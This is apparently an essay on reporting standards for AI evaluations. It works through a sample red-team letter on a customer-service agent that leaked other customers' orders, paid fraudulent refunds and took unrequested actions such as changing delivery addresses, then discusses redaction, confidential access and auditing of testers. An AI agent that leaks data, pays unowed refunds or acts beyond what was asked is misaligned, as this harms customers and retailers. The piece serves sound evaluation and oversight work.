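> Fernhill Security tested version 4.2 of Larkspur's customer-service agent from September 7 to 25, 2026, and retested it on October 12 and 13. The agent ran on the August 12 release of the language model Corvid 3, with Larkspur's standard instructions and message filter switched on. In a copy of the live service with invented customers, it could look up orders, change delivery details and issue refunds of up to $50. Larkspur chose the scope, which excluded its cloud accounts and any tools that retailers add themselves. Two testers worked for 14 days each, including the retest. They could read the agent's instructions and its record of actions, but could not examine the language model. We sent 1,200 hostile messages asking for other customers' orders, and 36 succeeded. After repairs, 3 of the same 1,200 succeeded, as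 did 6 of 400 new ones. Another 800 messages asked for refunds that nobody was owed. The agent paid 11 before the repairs and none after. In 1,000 ordinary requests after the repairs, it took four actions that the customer had not asked for, such as changing a delivery address. The order leak is not fully fixed, and Larkspur plans another repair by November 30. We rate the leak medium because each success exposes one order. Larkspur has told us of no incidents with real customers. These results apply until March 31, 2027, or until Larkspur changes the model, the filter or the agent's tools, if that happens sooner. Larkspur paid us a fixed fee and says that nobody else has tested this version. Larkspur could correct errors and ask us to remove details that would help attackers, but could not change our conclusions. We removed the wording of the successful messages, which does not affect the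 results.

This fits on a page, and nothing in it contradicts the short letter. Fernhill could have sent either one after the same test.

The retailer can see from the long letter that the repair worked much better on the old messages than on new ones. Larkspur probably blocked particular tricks and left some of the underlying weakness in place. The success rate for new messages was 1.5 per cent, but with only 400 attempts the true rate could be from about 0.6 to 3.2 per cent. That range includes the 3 per cent from before the repairs. The retailer might reasonably keep order look-up switched off, or require customers to log in first, until Larkspur finishes the repair.

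The refunds look much less worrying. By the rule of three, no successes in 800 attempts means a rate below about 0.4 per cent for messages like these. A thousand fraudulent requests would then cost the retailer up to about four refunds, or $200. Real attackers will adapt, so the rate could be higher, but a large shop can bear even ten times that loss. The loss is small mainly because each refund is limited to $50, which the short letter doesn't mention.

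The four unrequested actions resemble Anthropic's October cases more than anything else in the letter does, because nobody was attacking the agent. At 5,000 requests a week, the retailer should expect about 20 such actions weekly, and it can judge whether its staff could find and reverse them.

The retailer can also ask Larkspur which model the agent runs on today, and discard the results if it isn't the August release of Corvid 3. The letter doesn't help with the tools the retailer plans to add, but the retailer at least knows it will have to test those itself.

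### Objections

An attacker who read the long letter would learn that the order leak is still unfixed and roughly how many messages it takes to exploit. That risk is real but small in this case, since anyone who can open the chat window can learn the same things by trying hostile messages. If a single message could expose every order, Fernhill should publish only that a serious finding is unfixed, explain it privately to Larkspur's customers, and add the details after the repair.

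Small firms have a better complaint, which is that documentation takes too much work. Reuel and colleagues observe that forms and checklists for AI evaluations take a lot of mental effort, duplicate work across teams and have never been widely adopted. The typical benchmark in their collection has only 10.7 per cent of the documentation they looked for. They designed their own reporting tool to draw on existing records and to be useful even when only partly filled in.

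The same approach would work for letters. A testing firm already has the dates, the version, the scope and the days worked in its contract and notes, so adding them should take an hour or two. Testing costs more, because someone has to design 1,200 messages and check the replies. A small vendor could pay for 100 attempts and report that number, or write "not tested" beside an item, and either would be more useful to the retailer than the word "strong".

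Companies might also test less if they had to publish what they found. The worry is plausible. Over the year, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and repeatedly disclosed incidents, and each disclosure brought bad publicity. A company that had never searched would have had nothing to disclose. Curi and colleagues report that the White House now says AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, though its statement did not set out penalties. Penalties that applied only to incidents a company knew about would give companies a reason not to look for them.

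A disclosure duty that begins with a test discourages testing. Tying the duty to a sale or release avoids this, because a vendor that skipped the test has to say so. California's transparency reports work roughly this way, since they are due when a developer releases a model. Buyers can do the same in their contracts by asking for all eight items and treating "no test" as a bad answer. Publishing the size of a search also helps companies that search thoroughly, because readers can see that a lack of findings isn't due to a lack of searching. A company could still choose easy tests, but a reader who sees the number of attempts and the exclusions might notice.

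Finally, vendors can learn to fill in any template, as the accusations against Delve suggest. The same could happen with eight required items, and Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Specific numbers are somewhat harder to copy than general praise, because anyone who had letters from two vendors would find it odd if both reported exactly 36 successes in 1,200 attempts, but they are still easy to invent. Somebody therefore has to check a sample of letters against the testers' records. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation, with government approval of its standards. Until one exists, buyers could ask the testing firm to rerun 50 of the messages while they watch.

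### What private readers and regulators should get

Publishing everything would be a mistake even if companies were willing. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust in the most advanced AI systems, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Companies already share sensitive information under strict terms with financial auditors, possible buyers of the business and product-testing laboratories. Each reader's access should depend on the decision that reader has to make.

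A retailer about to connect an agent to its customer records needs more than the public letter. Under a confidentiality agreement, Larkspur could give the retailer the full findings on the order leak, the planned repair and a way to run the hostile messages against the retailer's own set-up. The retailer doesn't need details of how someone might get help with a biological weapon from the underlying model, and every extra reader of those details adds to the risk of a leak.

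People whose systems a model has touched should get a full account before the public hears about it. The Philadelphia police could not search their records for the false tip until Anthropic told them about it. They needed the date and the page, which would have been of little use to most other readers.

Regulators should be able to see the unredacted report, the names of affected organisations and the contract between the company and its assessor. They can compare companies in ways that METR avoided in its public report, and notice when the same attack works on several models. This access is useful only if the regulator has staff who can judge what they read. The AI Security Institute has people who run such tests, but a consumer protection office with one technical adviser might do better to hire an assessor.

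Whoever receives more confidential detail must be able to protect it. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses with confidential information and reviews what went wrong in each. A developer could reasonably ask a regulator or a large customer to do the same. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the assessor's team read it on the developer's premises. Under that arrangement, a second assessor could have read some of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report on research speed and told the public whether it agreed with METR.
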